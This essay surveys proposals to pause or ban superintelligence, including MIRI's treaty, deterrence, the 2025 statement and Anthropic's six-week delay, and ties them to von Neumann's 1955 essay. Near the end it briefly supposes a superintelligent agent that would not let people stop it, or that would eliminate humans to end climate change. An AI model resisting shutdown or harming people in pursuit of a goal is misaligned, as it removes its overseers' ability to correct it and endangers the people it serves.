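The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), sets out a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. That might take decades, so the treaty would impose a very long pause rather than a permanent ban.

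The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations. Training would require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and would be illegal above that. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models.

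Verification would start with the hardware:

- Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.
- Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored site.
- Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. This is feasible because only ASML makes the essential machines and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the processors.
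- At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

The treaty's most contentious part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. The treaty would therefore forbid work on more efficient training, and officials would interview the researchers capable of it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. This is an example of von Neumann's intertwining premise, since limiting one kind of machine soon requires limiting the science around it. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative.

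A separate MIRI post, which doesn't mention von Neumann, answers the objection that a ban must be worldwide. It argues that a country outside the treaty would struggle to train a leading model if the members controlled the chips, and that the chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete. This is a good reply as long as the members control the chip supply. China is trying to build its own supply chain, but progress is slow, and it would be a founding member of the treaty anyway.

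The reply is weaker if the violator is one of the founders, the United States or China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two countries would govern the treaty through a council that decides unanimously, so either could block a ruling against itself. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force. But if one of the two superpowers cheated, only the other would be strong enough to stop it, so the draft relies on two rivals to watch each other instead of on von Neumann's world authority.

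### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on rivalry between states. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and they call a treaty without verification "toothless". In their view, a state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence should expect them to disable the project before it succeeded. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

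This kind of deterrence accepts that von Neumann's competitive premium exists and tries to cancel it. It discourages cheating by removing the gain, rather than by threatening a penalty as a treaty does. It needs no world authority and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, no "lengthy treaty negotiations".

AI deterrence requires governments to see what their rivals are doing and judge it correctly. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the same data centre can serve ordinary customers one month and train a dangerous model the next. A government that misjudged a rival's project could start the war it hoped to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make their red lines clear and allow some inspection, and they do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They point out that states also had to work to maintain nuclear deterrence, for example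 through the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Von Neumann's doubts about a passive balance between the superpowers have so far proved too pessimistic, though the Cuban missile crisis nearly confirmed them.

Both the treaty and the standoff depend on checking what a rival is doing, and the methods for that are still immature. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and conclude that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. The governments have started with something simpler. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing were developing a channel to alert each other to serious incidents involving their most advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel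 for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026), but he gave no start date.

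## Small decisions or a pause: how the essay is used in arguments about AI

Having ruled out bans, von Neumann relied on human judgment. He wrote "For progress there is no cure", meaning that no single measure would remove the danger. The line can sound fatalistic when quoted alone, but he thought people could still be more or less safe, depending on how well they decided. He called the measures he had in mind "opportunistic", and the only requirements he specified were "patience, flexibility, intelligence". He also asked whether people could adjust "with the necessary speed", and answered only by pointing to humanity's record.

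### When small decisions are enough

Von Neumann never said so, but a series of small decisions works only if people notice their errors in time, survive them, and decide as fast as the danger develops.

Aviation meets all these conditions. In the 1950s several de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in flight. Everyone could see that something was wrong, each crash killed dozens of people rather than millions, and the manufacturer had time to strengthen the cabin. Nielsen (2026) reports in *Which Future?* that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years.

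Asbestos was different, because the diseases it causes take decades to appear, and by then builders had used it widely. Nuclear testing came closer to an error that nobody could survive. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. In 1946, physicists had also calculated whether such a bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about the lithium rather than the atmosphere.

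A calculation shows how much a society's survival can depend on repairing its mistakes. Suppose a society makes 1,000 dangerous decisions, with a 99.9% chance of getting each one right. If every mistake is fatal, the society has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. If it can catch and repair 99 of every 100 mistakes, its chance rises to 99%. To do as well without repairs, it would need a 99.999% chance of getting each decision right.

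By von Neumann's own account, day-to-day judgment was already too slow for part of the problem in 1955. He recalled a remark from the First World War that the admiral of the British fleet could "lose the British Empire in one afternoon". But he thought navies of that time were fairly safe from technological surprise, whereas nuclear forces would have no time to adapt to one.

AI could make fixing problems as they arise too slow for many more dangers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Nielsen (2025) agrees in *ASI existential risk* that this approach has mostly worked, but points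 out that it assumes abilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. AI may also help people spot and repair errors. But many defences, such as new building standards or mass vaccination, need a whole society to act, and better software will not speed up parliaments much.

### Has humanity really come through before?

Von Neumann's one ground for hope was that humanity had survived similar tests before. But if it had failed one completely, nobody would be left to say so, as Max Tegmark pointed out in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from 2025. Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technology. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on Amodei, compares the last-minute escapes he trusts in to the lucky escapes of Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer, who survive because the script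 requires it.

To illustrate the objection, suppose humanity has faced five deadly tests, with a 99% chance of passing each in a safe world and a 50% chance in a dangerous one. It would pass all five about 95% of the time in the safe world and 3% in the dangerous one, so its record of survival seems to favour the safe world by about 30 to 1. But anyone who looks back will find that humanity passed, whichever world they live in. On the strictest version of the objection, the record is therefore no evidence of which world that is.

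That goes too far. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

A bigger weakness in von Neumann's argument is that most of the earlier tests were not very similar to the current one. Before 1945 no state could have ended humanity, so people's survival of earlier wars is weak evidence that they would survive a war that could. Nielsen dates the ability to threaten everyone to about 1960. He notes that the world has gone 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki without another nuclear attack, and asks whether it can go another 81, or a thousand. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for cases where the only evidence is an unbroken run of successes, puts the chance of *m* more good years after *n*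 good ones at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). That gives about 50% for another 81 years and 8% for a thousand.

Near misses are better evidence, because people survive to report them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Nielsen credits each with preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange. Both made the kind of small, correct decision von Neumann recommended, but it is not reassuring that so much depended on one man each time.

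### What readers take from the essay

Few people campaigning for or against an AI ban appear to cite the essay. Its readers more often treat it as an early warning about technology in general. *Can We Survive Technology by John von Neumann*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents it as a work on global catastrophic risks, while the business speaker Peter Hinssen finds hope and realism in it as well as caution (*For Progress, There Is No Cure*).

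Michael Nielsen applies von Neumann's essay to AI in the most detail. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) quotes von Neumann at length to argue that the main issue with a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is how much power it confers, whether on its user or on itself. He thinks this matters more than whether the system would escape human control, which many people worry about, because a perfectly obedient system could still do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. The claim that danger is intrinsic to technological power comes from von Neumann's essay. Nielsen adds the fear that AI will give this power to small groups, whereas von Neumann was worried about states.

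In *Which Future?*, Nielsen applies this view to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Nielsen thinks anyone could quickly undo this by training the model further on those viruses, because it was released openly. He compares alignment to making matches "safe". Societies control fire mainly by protecting everything around the match, with building codes, better materials and alarms. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this by 2014. Nielsen wants similar protection against what AI will make possible, and writes that civilisation must solve the alignment problem "over and over again".

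That is close to von Neumann's advice, although Nielsen asks for much more in the way of institutions. His comparison is a little unfair to alignment, since a model on a company's own servers, unlike a match, can refuse a dangerous request. But the refusal protects people only until someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards, which currently takes months.

Another reader of the essay thought its advice sounded a lot like what alignment researchers have been trying to do. The comparison fits researchers who test and correct each model as it comes, but it is less apt for those who hope to solve alignment once and for all, because von Neumann thought it unreasonable to demand a complete recipe in advance.

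The blogger Scott Alexander was less impressed by the advice. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a von Neumann biography, he says the essay is as lucid as a mathematical proof, but that the ending sounds like the smartest man in the world "admitting he's not sure what to do". That is a fair reading of the last page, but von Neumann was quite sure what would not work, and opponents of AI bans can use that part of the essay.

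### From prohibition to pause

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, opposes a ban on superintelligence. In his opening statement in the debate with Tegmark, he makes a similar argument to von Neumann's, though he doesn't mention him. Ball argues that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems people want, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics and speeds up science without threatening anyone. He also doubts that governments would cooperate, and fears that they would create a global cartel if they did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great.

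Supporters of a pause can reply that von Neumann argued against lasting prohibition, and a pause is temporary. They can also point out that he conceded "even a few years' gain may be important", though he was writing about military secrecy, not bans. His reasoning may still apply, because a few years of secrecy give a country time to prepare, and a few years of pause could do the same. But this argument gives little support to the longest proposals. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

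A pause can also be one of von Neumann's small decisions. A company that postpones a training run until it has checked its safeguards is using day-to-day judgment. Stopping part of an industry for over a decade is not a small decision, though governments could review it every year.

The argument from speed is stronger, because it uses von Neumann's own remedy, deciding day by day, to justify the restraint he dismissed. If AI systems begin to design their successors with little human involvement, human reaction times will no longer limit the pace of development, contrary to his assumption. People who want to decide day by day will then have to slow development down. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

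Von Neumann also treated technology as a neutral means. The AI researcher Mary-Anne Williams, writing in Asia Times, argues that a superintelligent agent would be different. In her thought experiment, an agent told to end climate change might decide to eliminate humans because they cause it. Nielsen would say that the power is dangerous whether the technology is a tool or an agent. But the difference matters for von Neumann's remedy, because people can correct a mistake with a tool by ceasing to use it, and an agent might not let them stop it.

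The usual reply is that a pause ends and rivals catch up in the meantime. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, a six-week halt would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead, and a three-year halt would erase a lead at least three times as long.

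This is a good argument against a long pause by one country alone. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project largely accepts it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. His plan therefore depends on whether the two countries could check on each other.

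### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

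This "prohibition" is a pause, because it has conditions for ending, though even the signatories disagree about this. Williams calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasts it with the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, describes it as a call for not building superintelligence for now (Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*).

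If nobody can ever meet the conditions, the pause becomes a prohibition in practice, and von Neumann's objections apply again. Ball thinks this is likely. He argues that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, and the ban would forbid that to everyone except perhaps an approved monopoly. He told critics that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", because his worry was the "until proven safe" part.

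Tegmark replies that governments already handle this problem with medicines and reactors. A company must satisfy independent experts that the risk is low enough. For a reactor, he says, it must show by calculation that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years. Under the same approach, the law would not need to define superintelligence. This answers Ball's worry about definitions fairly well, but it is less convincing on testing. A drug company can begin with a few volunteers, so any harm is limited to them. The harm from a trial of a superintelligence might spread further. Developers could test weaker systems first and work upwards, but someone would have to judge when the next step is too dangerous, and the statement doesn't address that.

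It also leaves enforcement open. Alexander defended it by arguing that people can agree on a goal first and work out the plan later. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which people wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". But a country that banned child labour was in no danger from a neighbour that allowed it, so each could act alone. A ban on superintelligence would have to cover every country able to build it, which is the problem von Neumann raised.

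Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, which is a slightly different claim. The better figure for his case is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The demand has since spread beyond AI researchers. The backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The declaration, as it appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for consensus that developing superintelligence "can be done" safely, whereas the 2025 statement said "will be done". The new wording is easier to satisfy, since scientists might agree that a safe method exists without trusting every company to use it.

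### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he could extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

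Amodei rejects pausing AI development in the same essay. He prefers the word "pacing", but his delay is a pause in the ordinary sense, limited to one activity at one company. It is also a good example of a small decision, because the company made it before anything went wrong and can reverse it.

The AI Futures Project made median estimates of how long this and other measures would delay later milestones. Its estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain. For these, the project assumed that developers would apply the wait to successive models as AI takes over more of the research.

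| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the delayed run can start with better methods. The delays add up because the waiting period applies to each new model. Anthropic will try the 14-day version as an experiment.

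The delay therefore does almost nothing to hold back dangerous AI, but it looks more useful as a way to prepare for it. Anthropic gets six weeks to work on security and alignment, while dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would, so the delay is worthwhile if the company uses the time well. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a sham.

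Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He is more hopeful than von Neumann, who promised only relative safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's view an "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that good practice solves most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks that even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what superintelligence would need. For now, Anthropic decides for itself whether it has done enough to resume in January. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public.
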